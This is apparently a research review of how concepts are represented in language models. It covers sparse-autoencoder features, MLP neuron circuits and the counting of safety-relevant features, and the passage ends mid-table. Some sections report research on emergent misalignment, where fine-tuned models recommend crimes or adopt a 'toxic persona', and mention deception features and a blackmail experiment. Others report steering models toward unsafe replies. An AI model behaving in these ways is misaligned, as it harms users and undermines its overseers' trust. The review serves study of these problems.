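In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) studied how feature stability depends on the number of active features, $k$. They used the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and called a feature stable if it had a counterpart in each of two other runs.

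| Active features per token ($k$) | Stable features |
|---|---|
| 64 | 64% |
| 128 | 56% |
| 256 | 3% |

At $k = 256$, most features were dead, but only about 16 percent of the live ones were stable. This model's residual stream has only 512 dimensions, so 256 active features may be far too many. If so, the result fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's warning about a high L0.

Lim and colleagues also looked for ways to predict a feature's stability without training several SAEs. The best single predictor was crowding, the average similarity between a feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Crowding predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for how often the feature was active. Crowded features reappeared more often than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave an SAE more freedom in placing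 its directions. The crowded features were also active on the same tokens as their counterparts, so these were not just chance matches with a nearby direction.

A concept that has split into many similar features is likely to form a crowded region. These features may therefore reappear with every seed, so a reproducible set of toxicity features would not show that the model itself divides toxicity that way. All runs in this study also received the training data in the same order, which probably made them more alike.

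### Features that are active much of the time

Some SAE features are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that many of these dense features reflect real signals in the model, although they look like a failure of training and some researchers have tried to get rid of them.

Researchers took an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace of its dense features from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect. If dense features were only a side effect of training, they should have reappeared in both cases.

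Many dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE feature can't have a negative activation, so a signal that can be positive or negative along one direction needs two features. If a model represented tone on a single scale from friendly to hostile, its SAE would probably use one feature for each end, so two features would represent one dimension.

Other dense features seem to change their meaning with the context. One pair in layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from its search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model with pairs like this and asked a language model which feature's examples each continuation resembled. For the most effective pairs, the answer was unclear for 2 to 5 percent of continuations when the examples came from the same text, but for 53 to 80 percent when they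 came from other texts. Such a feature might help track an insult in one conversation and be unrelated to toxicity in the next, so a probe trained on many texts would miss it.

Other types of dense features tracked the position in a sentence or paragraph, or how certain the model's next-word prediction was. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

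### How many features capture a concept best?

Zhang and colleagues also counted features directly for 15 concepts. Ten were types of object in Imagenette, a small photo dataset, and five were the star ratings of sentences from Yelp reviews. The counts don't cover toxicity, and they come from SAEs applied to vectors from an image model and a text-embedding model, not from a language model that generates text.

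For each concept, Zhang and colleagues ranked the features by F1 and combined the best ones, up to 20. An input counted as an example of the concept only if all the chosen features were active. With ReLU SAEs, 13 of the 15 concepts scored best with several features. For photographs of tench, a type of fish, five features raised F1 from 0.45 to 0.77. But across both ReLU and Top-K SAEs, 12 of the 15 concepts scored best with a single Top-K feature.

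Geometry explains much of the difference between ReLU and Top-K features. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can pick out a concept at the edge of the data but not one surrounded by other concepts. In a two-dimensional test, one ReLU feature reached an F1 of 0.41 on a surrounded concept, while seven together enclosed it and reached 0.89. A Top-K feature is active only if it is also among the strongest features on that input, so competing features add boundaries. A count of one Top-K feature is therefore slightly misleading, because whether that feature is active depends on all the others.

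Even a concept that needs only one boundary can take several features if the SAE's boundaries are in the wrong places. In the same two-dimensional data, one ReLU feature could perfectly separate a concept at the edge, but in one SAE the best single feature reached only 0.48, and three together reached nearly 1. So we can't tell from the number of features alone whether the concept or the SAE is responsible.

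This count is also unsuitable for a concept that has split across features, because it requires all of them to be active. If an SAE had one feature for insults and another for threats, requiring both would miss most toxic text. The best score might come from one feature, although covering the concept would take two. A probe that adds up features would count both.

### Telling a complex concept from a broken one

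Some concepts have several dimensions in the model. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days of the week in a loop, which no single direction can represent, and colours on a curved surface. When they moved the activations gradually from one day towards the next, the probabilities of the model's answers also changed smoothly, so the model uses this arrangement.

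An SAE can represent the loop of days of the week with a small group of features that work together to represent every day. It can also cover the loop with tiles, such as one feature for each day, which takes seven features for a shape that may need only two dimensions. Features in a group tend to be active together, while tiles tend to exclude each other. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs mix the two, with many redundant features that each cover part of the shape. They used patterns of activity to work out which features belong to the same concept.

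Activation patterns alone can't show whether the model or the SAE has divided a concept. Features that tile a real loop don't fire together, and neither do the insult and slur features in the absorption example. A better test would intervene on the model, as Chanin and colleagues did with "short". For toxicity, a researcher could find the direction shared by insults, threats, slurs and obscenity and remove it from each toxicity feature's direction. They could then ablate only what remains of each feature and measure how toxic the model's text is.

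If ablating the remainders made no difference, the features would be pieces of a single direction that the SAE had split. If the remainder of the threat feature still affected toxicity, the concept would have more than one dimension in the model. The researcher would have to measure toxicity in the text rather than train another linear probe, because removing one direction is always enough to make linear probes fail on a yes-or-no label. Repeating the test with other seeds, widths and values of L0 would also help, since a dimension that belongs to the model should appear in every case.

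## Are MLP neurons as sparse as learned features after all?

On one grammar task, MLP neurons are about as sparse as SAE features. Llama 3.1 8B needs only around 200 MLP neurons to make a verb agree with its subject. This 2026 result goes against the view, which most of the field had held for years, that neurons are less sparse than learned features.

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues had found mixed evidence using sparse probing. They found a single neuron for French, but for "social security" only a group of neurons that each responded to several unrelated things. Early layers tended to represent word-level patterns with combinations of neurons, whereas middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broader context. Representations were sparser on average in larger models, though some concepts split into narrower ones as models grew.

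The mixed neurons had more influence on later research. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and SAEs became the standard alternative. Researchers then traced behaviours through SAE features and seldom checked whether neurons would have worked as well.

### Circuits for subject–verb agreement

A circuit is the set of units and connections in a model that produces a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest circuits behind subject-verb agreement, using a benchmark of four sentence templates from earlier work on SAE circuits. In one template, the model must continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". Others put a clause between the subject and its verb, or ask for the verb inside the clause. Every sentence has a counterfactual version in which the subject's number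 changes. For each template, the team used 300 pairs to choose units and 40 others to test them.

They compared several kinds of unit in Llama 3.1 8B, including MLP activations, MLP outputs, residual dimensions and the features of Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs. The SAEs they used have eight times as many features as input dimensions. For each kind of unit, they ranked the units and plotted faithfulness and completeness as they added lower-ranked ones to the circuit.

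### Integrated gradients and RelP

Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would take too long. Using gradients is much faster, because one backward pass through the model gives the rate at which the metric $m$ changes with each neuron's activation. Multiplying that rate by the difference in the neuron's activation between the two sentences gives a rough estimate of the neuron's effect on $m$.

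The estimate fails when the rate isn't constant. Suppose the metric rises one for one with a neuron's activation until the activation reaches 1, then levels off. If the activation is 0 on the counterfactual sentence and 3 on the original, the neuron's true effect is 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero.

Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient over the whole path between the two activations. If $v'$ is the activation on the counterfactual sentence and $\Delta v$ is the difference, then

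$$\text{IG}(v) = \Delta v \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{\,v' + \alpha\,\Delta v} d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for a third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct. In practice, researchers have to approximate the integral. With ten evenly spaced steps, as in the agreement experiments, three steps fall on the rising part, so the score is 0.9. Each step takes its own backward pass, and the results can be noisy in deep models.

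RelP needs only one backward pass, through a version of the model that replaces every nonlinear operation with a linear one. Llama's MLP blocks use the function SiLU, which multiplies $x$ by the logistic function $\sigma(x)$. RelP computes $\sigma(x)$ as usual but then treats it as a constant. For example, SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.28 at $x = -1.28$, where its ordinary gradient is zero. RelP instead uses a slope of $\sigma(-1.28) = 0.22$, and 0.22 × −1.28 recovers the whole output.

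Where the model multiplies two numbers, as gated MLPs do, RelP halves the gradient to each of them. Otherwise each would get full credit for the product and the total would come out twice as large as it should. The score is then

$$\text{RelP}(v) = \Delta v\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{lin}}}{\partial v}$$

where $m_{\text{lin}}$ is the metric in the linear version. RelP also holds the attention pattern constant, so a neuron gets no credit for changing which earlier words the model attends to.

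Both methods only rank the units. Arora and colleagues tested the chosen circuits in the original model, so a poor ranking could make a circuit larger than necessary but couldn't make a bad circuit look good. The circuit sizes they report are therefore upper limits for both neurons and SAE features.

### A hundredfold difference between activations and outputs

With integrated gradients (IG), circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. Both come from the same MLP blocks, but the outputs have passed through a matrix that mixes the neurons' activations.

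If a single neuron controlled agreement, the circuit would contain one unit when counted in MLP activations. If that neuron's value vector had entries of equal size in all 4,096 output coordinates, and each contributed equally to the effect, keeping 90 percent of the effect would take 3,687 units when counted in MLP outputs. Real circuits involve many neurons that share the same output coordinates, so the ratio of output units to activation units should be lower. Arora and colleagues suggest that the likely explanation for the difference is the privileged basis of MLP activations.

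This casts doubt on some earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs. Fereidouni and colleagues, for example, compared SAE features with residual dimensions, so their results don't show how MLP neurons would have performed.

Under IG, the neurons were still somewhat less sparse than SAE features, but RelP closed that gap. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four templates. RelP slightly improved the circuits for SAEs trained on MLP outputs but didn't improve those for SAEs trained on the residual stream. Further tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B supported the same conclusion.

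In the circuits, each of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 MLP neurons counts as a separate unit at every token. Even a two-token prompt like "The parents" therefore has more than 900,000 units, and the circuit uses about one in 4,600 of them.

The 200 neurons, however, are only those that distinguish singular from plural, a smaller set than all the neurons needed to produce the right verb. Ablation fixes each neuron outside the circuit at its average activation over the benchmark's sentences, so a neuron that signals "a verb comes next" equally in every sentence still contributes. The attention blocks also keep running.

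One rule favoured the SAEs. Their circuits could include the SAE's reconstruction error, which is the whole vector of activity that the SAE did not reconstruct, and count it as one unit, the same as a single feature.

### Sentences without a counterfactual partner

Agreement is unusually easy to study because its examples can be paired with sentences that differ by one word. A toxic comment rarely has a harmless counterpart that close, so a method that required pairs would be of little use for toxicity.

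Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the search with only the original sentences, though they still used pairs to evaluate the circuits. They set $v'$ to zero, so $\Delta v$ became the neuron's full activation. This is a harder test, because a neuron with a large activation on every sentence now has a large $\Delta v$ even if it has nothing to do with number. MLP activations again gave considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives, and RelP still needed fewer neurons than IG.

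The connections were less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the team removed the weakest connections and found that they had to keep about 100,000 to reach 80 percent faithfulness. That is far more than a person could read through, even though the list of neurons is short.

### From Dallas to Austin

The second main experiment examined how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Earlier work at Anthropic had used a cross-layer transcoder to find groups of features for these steps in a different model.

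RelP, run without pairs, picked out 257 neurons for the Dallas question. From these, Arora and colleagues selected 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, which matched the categories in the earlier work. To test their effect, they multiplied each group's activations by its own constant between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state.

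One neuron had a surprisingly large effect across the 50 questions. Its description mentions the word "is" in connection with state capitals, and rescaling it could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions. So a step of reasoning can depend heavily on one neuron.

The neurons matched concepts less closely than the group names suggest. The "Dallas" group has two neurons, one mainly for Houston and the other for various places in Texas. The group for saying "Austin" includes a neuron whose automatic description links it to words ending in "un". The model seems to identify Dallas by combining neurons for related things, and people had to use their judgement to group those neurons together.

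### How many jobs does one neuron have?

Circuit size doesn't indicate whether the neurons in a circuit are monosemantic. To investigate this, Cammarata audited neurons in Qwen3-32B, judging each neuron's positive and negative activations, or poles, separately. Roughly 90 percent of poles had one main function, about 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and the percentages a rough guide.

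Whether MLP neurons are as sparse as learned features depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An auditor who treats these as separate functions will find fewer neurons with a single function. Some apparent extra functions were artifacts of the audit tool, which looked only at the preceding text. In several such cases, the Titanic neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat".

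Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new uses from old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

The essay also revisits InceptionV1, the image model whose neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts became the standard example of polysemanticity. In the original model, almost no neurons in the last layer were interpretable. After Cammarata retrained it with newer design improvements but the same size and data, 99 to 100 percent of them were. This is good evidence that the original model wasn't polysemantic simply because it had too few neurons. It is weaker evidence about language models, which must represent many more concepts.

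According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda called it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. How much combinations of neurons matter may be the most important question for toxicity, and Cammarata concedes in the same report that it is still open.

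Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed the essay with a more technical study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output, rather than looking only at which texts activate it. They clustered these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

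They also had AI agents describe each neuron and tested whether the description predicted the neuron's behaviour. Given the description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73 percent of the ablation damage that the method could repair at best. But random text is an easy comparison, so a description that said only "profanity" would pass the first test for a neuron specific to threats, as long as the threats contained swearwords.

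### Reading a neuron by its output

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to reach their 1 percent estimate of how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to show which concepts a model is ready to output as words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to produce one linear map per layer that translates internal vectors into words. Applied to a neuron's value vector, it shows which words the neuron promotes.

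The 1 percent figure is therefore narrower than it may sound. A neuron can add different concepts on different occasions without adding them at the same time. The lens could also fail to detect a concept. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average, and that their improved lens reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

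Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Researchers can therefore directly compare neurons in different layers that contribute to the same concept.

The most relevant result for toxicity is that most of the many neurons behind a fact represented concepts related to it. A fact can therefore be distributed across many neurons and still be interpreted by examining them individually.

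### How many neurons are active at once

The main appeal of an SAE is that few of its features are active on a token. To see whether neurons are nearly as sparse, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest neuron activations on each token and measured how much the model's loss rose. They used a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each large MLP block with many small ones, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of the chosen experts' activations raised the loss by only 2.9 percent.

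inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that this leaves 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer, but that the test didn't touch another expert, which is active on every token. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons. Ranking all of them together brought the requirement down to 12 percent, or roughly 550 per layer.

The reply then applied the same limit of 2.9 percent to 23 open models. In all four families of ordinary, "dense" models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

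| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so its 286,000 neurons come to about 4,600 per layer. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active features in the layer they covered. By this measure, SAEs are much sparser than the neurons of a dense model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction can raise loss by much more than 2.9 percent. An SAE held to that limit might need many more active features.

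These numbers are consistent with the agreement result because, like L0, they cover everything active on a token, and only a small part of that concerns whether the subject is singular or plural.

### Why toxicity can still take thousands of neurons

Yang and colleagues found that 256 toxicity-aligned neurons accounted for only 3.1 percent of DPO's effect in the same model that needs about 200 neurons for agreement. A real difference between the concepts could explain this gap, but so could other differences between the experiments.

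The agreement circuit consists of neurons selected for their estimated effect on the answer, including effects through later layers, whereas the toxicity study selected neurons whose value vectors point along a probe direction. If an early neuron responded to a hostile conversation and activated the neurons that promote insults, RelP could find it, but ranking neurons by direction would probably miss it. The toxicity study also measured how much of a training method's effect the neurons explain, which can be small even if those neurons matter a great deal in the original model.

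Agreement is also much narrower than toxicity. Its metric compares two forms of one verb in sentences built from four templates, whereas toxicity covers any choice of words over 20 generated tokens, after 1,199 prompts. Suppose there were 50 kinds of toxic continuation, and each used 100 neurons common to all kinds and 100 specific to its own. Each continuation would then have a circuit of 200 neurons, as small as the one for agreement, but toxicity as a whole would involve 100 + 50 × 100 = 5,100 neurons.

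An audit like Cammarata's could still classify each of the 5,100 neurons as having a single function, such as promoting slurs or responding to threats of violence.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) comes closer to testing this on harmful text. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they write, without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but usually less well than trained classifiers, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. This suggests that individual neurons carry a useful part of such concepts. Classifiers may do better because the rest is spread over other neurons, or just because labelled examples help.

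A more direct test would combine the two lines of work by using RelP, without pairs, to rank neurons on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The metric would be the difference between the logits of toxic and harmless next words. If a few hundred neurons were enough for each prompt but the sets barely overlapped between prompts, toxicity would be sparse within each prompt but distributed across many neurons overall. If the same few hundred were enough for most prompts, the earlier counts of thousands would reflect the method more than the model.

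The choice of text would matter too, since a small circuit found on ordinary insults might fail on a prompt written to get round safety training. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters argues that interpretability results should hold on unfamiliar input such as jailbreaks and gibberish, because predicting unexpected behaviour is one of the field's original aims.

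### The case for learned features

The strongest reason to keep using SAEs is that some concepts may correspond to combinations of neurons rather than individual ones. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda observe in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that interpretable features are typically combinations of extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. To address this, they use transcoders, which learn to imitate an MLP block's computation with sparse features instead of reconstructing its activations. Some behaviours, such as grammatical agreement, don't need learned sparse features, but agreement is a single grammatical distinction.

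SAEs also cover more of the model than MLP neurons, which describe only the MLP blocks. Researchers can train SAEs on attention outputs or on the residual stream, where the model's own coordinates correspond poorly to its concepts. If attention moves information about an insult from one word to another, MLP neurons alone can't show how.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to understand easily, and they call for better ways to group neurons. Training an SAE on MLP activations is one way to do this, since each SAE feature is a weighted group of neurons. But an SAE introduces reconstruction error, feature splitting and absorption, and researchers who want to follow a concept through training have to train or adapt an SAE for each version of the model.

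MLP neurons are already part of the model and need no extra training, so Arora and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new kind of learned feature compare it with them first. For toxicity, this would mean partially suppressing MLP activations in the same way that Fereidouni and colleagues suppressed SAE features and residual dimensions, then comparing how much toxicity each method removes when all of them do equal damage to the rest of the model.

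## Do other safety-relevant concepts follow the same pattern as toxicity?

Other safety-relevant concepts broadly follow the same pattern as toxicity. Researchers can find hundreds of features that respond to a subject such as pornography, yet amplifying just one of them can greatly change the model's behaviour. It is harder to say whether some concepts take fewer dimensions than others, because almost every team has used its own counting method.

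### 1,758 safety features in a small model

Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAIL*, looked for features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. They trained SAEs with 20,480 features each on five of the model's layers and found 1,758 safety-related features, 309 of them for pornography.

They started from risky queries in more than 70 categories and had a language model rewrite each query without the risky concept, changing as little else as possible. If a feature is active on $a$ of the $n$ original queries in a category and on $b$ of the rewritten ones, it counts as safety-related when

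$$\text{precision} = \frac{a}{a+b} > 0.75 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{recall} = \frac{a}{n} > 0.2$$

This is a low bar, since a feature that is active on 24 of 100 originals and 6 of their rewrites passes, even though as a classifier it would be right on only 59 percent of the 200 texts. A single neuron in the example of toxicity spread over 100 neurons is about as accurate. Weng and colleagues set the recall threshold low on purpose, because a feature for one kind of pornography should miss the other kinds. The 1,758 features all have some connection to the four subjects, but a probe might need far fewer of them.

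The rewrites are also imperfect. In one pair, about a shooting game called Terror Attack, the rewrite changes "terrorist organizations" to "enemy forces" but keeps the title, so a feature for the word "terror" could be active on both versions and fail the precision test.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote a description of each feature. A model then tested each description by using it to predict which segments of a text would activate the feature. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.33, and 80 percent of the descriptions scored above 0.2, the level that Weng and colleagues treat as interpretable.

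The number of features depends heavily on the SAE. These are the counts for the MLP outputs of layer 17, where only the number of active features per token changes:

| Active features per token | Safety-related features |
|---|---|
| 20 | 366 |
| 200 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0 |

An SAE with 200 active features on the same layer's residual stream gave 505. Weng and colleagues also trained their SAEs on text about the four risky subjects, which probably gave those subjects more features than a general-purpose SAE would.

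### Websites, words and crimes

A specific entity may involve only a few of these features. Weng and colleagues asked the model about 20 pornographic websites, 50 times each, and compared its answers with the activations just after the web address. They found three features that tracked adult sites. One, in layer 26, responds to sexual content in several languages. The other two, in layer 17, respond more to surface clues such as typical web addresses.

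The layer 26 feature was mostly inactive on ordinary websites and on invented ones with pornographic-sounding names. When it was moderately active on an invented site, the model typically treated the site as real, so the feature seems to depend on how the model classifies the site rather than on how its name is spelled. But the feature can't be the whole mechanism, because the model identified OnlyFans as an adult site with high confidence even though all three features were barely active.

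Broader concepts seem to form gradually across layers. When a model was given a request about child trafficking, the features active in its early layers represented single words and simple ideas such as family relationships and trade. Features for exploitation and trafficking appeared in the middle layers, and a feature for content that requires moderation appeared in the last layer. The model refused the request in English but not in Hindi, where several exploitation features were weaker or inactive. This is only an illustration, since it covers a single request in five languages.

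These findings show where a concept can be detected. Weng and colleagues also tested the effect of intervening on two features. Amplifying a profanity feature raised the share of unsafe replies to abusive English messages from 0 to 98 percent and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 50 to 38 percent. Amplifying a pornography feature raised unsafe replies from 22 to 74 percent, but MMLU accuracy fell to 28 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The second result is weaker evidence about pornography because such a strong intervention also damaged most of the model's general knowledge.

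### The toxic persona and nine other features

Emergent misalignment is a much broader change in behaviour. A model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car repairs, begins to recommend crimes or talk about controlling people when asked unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) searched for the features behind this in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

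Their SAE had 2.1 million features for the model's middle layer, so they narrowed the search in stages. They took the 1,000 features whose activations rose most after fine-tuning and amplified each one in the original GPT-4o. They kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers, adjusted the amplification separately for each, and chose the ten with the strongest effect. They allowed at most 10 percent of the answers to be incoherent.

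The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its average activation also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones.

Despite its name, this feature represents a different concept from toxicity in Jigsaw's sense. It often activates most strongly on words with no obvious connection to malice, and it seems to represent what kind of character is speaking over a long passage.

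Of the other nine features, six involve sarcasm or something close to it, and three involve fiction or first-person narration. Amplifying the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas amplifying a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of misbehaviours, and none of these matched the effect of any single feature. One feature is enough to push GPT-4o into broad misbehaviour, but it doesn't account for everything that fine-tuning did. The total of ten features depends on where the team stopped.

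In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In each model, they picked about 30 features with relevant descriptions from those that fine-tuning had shifted most. A fifth of these, about six per model, caused misalignment when amplified. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62 percent of the answers misaligned, while fine-tuning made at most 35 percent misaligned.

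For three of the models, they also amplified 50 random features from the same heavily shifted group. The random features produced misaligned answers at most 0.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 2 to 5 percent for the selected ones. The size of a feature's shift didn't predict its effect. So fine-tuning changed many features that did little to cause the misbehaviour, just as DPO changed many neurons that probably had little to do with toxicity.

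Suppressing a feature that can cause misalignment does not always restore good behaviour. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the feature that had caused the most misalignment did not work consistently across models fine-tuned on medical, legal and security data. Those models may have become misaligned in a different way.

Fine-tuning amplified features for deception and manipulation, among others, but Vetter and colleagues measured misalignment as a whole, so their results don't include a separate count for deception. Emotion features are also hard to count. Only one of the desperation features in Anthropic's blackmail experiment drove the behaviour, so counting features by description would have given too high a total. For refusal, early work found that a single direction explained much of the behaviour, and later work found several directions.

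### Gender in a profession classifier

Research on social bias compares features and neurons more directly. Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained a classifier on activations from Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

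They found 67 SAE features that explained the classifier's decisions, inspected each by hand, and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. Many of these related to gender, such as features that promote female-associated words in women's biographies. The table shows how often the classifier's answers matched each person's profession and gender. A classifier that ignored gender would match the person's gender about half the time.

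| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| After zeroing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| After zeroing 55 features and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% |
| After ablating 55 neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% |

The neurons did worse even though Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to help choose them, but not to choose the features. They couldn't choose the neurons by hand because almost none were interpretable. However, the "neurons" were probably coordinates of layer outputs rather than MLP activations, and MLP activations did far better in Arora and colleagues' grammar tests.

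The 55 features came from several parts of the model, and the same information about gender may appear in many of them, so the total is not comparable with a count from one layer. The original SAEs also seem to have missed some relevant features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with SAEs specialised for rare concepts and raised accuracy on professions by a further 1.7 percent.

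### Hazardous knowledge

Unlearning methods are meant to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system, while leaving the rest of the model intact. The usual test is WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark), a set of multiple-choice questions on which random guessing scores 25 percent.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, made the first serious attempt to unlearn knowledge with SAEs. In one case study, they used a feature for natural selection and adaptation to change Gemma's answer to a question about bats and antibiotic resistance. Setting the feature's activation to zero had no effect, and the answer changed only when they clamped it at around −18. Like constant steering against toxicity, clamping a feature at a negative value does more than remove it.

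Intervening on 10 to 20 features made the model unlearn the answers to a large share of the hazardous biology questions. The side effects were similar to or larger than those of RMU, a fine-tuning method that disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text.

They also tested whether the features' directions mattered by clamping a random feature instead of the chosen one whenever the chosen one was active. This worked much less well than the original method in Gemma 2 2B, but about as well in the older Gemma 2B. The chosen features there may have served mainly to detect biology questions, with any large disturbance then being enough to spoil the answer.

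*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) improved results by making the intervention conditional. Its method first measures what share of a text's tokens activate any of the chosen features. If the share is higher than in 95 percent of ordinary texts, the method clamps all the chosen features at every token. Otherwise it does not intervene. The table gives accuracy on questions that Gemma 2 2B had always answered correctly before unlearning.

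| Method | Features used (biology, cybersecurity) | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed clamping, as in Farrell and colleagues | 5, 10 | 59.2% | 52.7% |
| RMU | None | 50.0% | 88.0% |
| Conditional clamping | 20, 30 | 29.6% | 26.7% |

The best number of features for biology was 5 with one method and 20 with the other. For cybersecurity, 30 was the largest number tested with conditional clamping, so a larger set might have done better.

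Conditional clamping kept more than 99 percent of the model's accuracy on selected MMLU questions. But the questions for the biology test covered history, geography, computer science and human aging, and the cybersecurity test used biology questions instead of computer science ones. Neither set would reveal much damage to harmless knowledge in the field being tested. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) also reports that a conditional method retained more safe knowledge than fixed clamping or RMU.

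*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) tested whether suppressing hazardous knowledge also harms neighbouring knowledge. It fine-tuned models to make the chosen features less active on hazardous text. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 68.3 to 30.9 percent, while accuracy on school and college biology fell only from 76.8 to 74.1 percent. RMU reduced accuracy on school and college biology to 67.8 percent. But the model's fluency score when writing about biology dropped from 1.24 to 0.77 out of 2 with CRISP, and to 0.56 with RMU.

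Among the features that Ashuach and colleagues suppressed in Gemma 2 2B, one was described as being about flowers and another about financial crises. The first was also active on text about viral replication, and the second on text about poisoning and terrorism. Suppressing such features could harm unrelated knowledge in ways that a biology test wouldn't detect. Ashuach and colleagues also warn that some of the hazardous knowledge may survive, spread across the model.

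Similar results are possible without SAE features. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirected the activations of another model, Zephyr-7B, without changing its weights. The model's accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell from 43.1 to 26.5 percent, while its MMLU accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Blocking an answer with 20 features is therefore weak evidence that those features store the knowledge.

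### Are narrow concepts more compact?

In these counts, concepts tied to particular words don't consistently take fewer dimensions than broad dispositions such as malice, though one might expect them to.

| Concept | Units | Count | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornographic websites | SAE features in two layers, Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | Reading |
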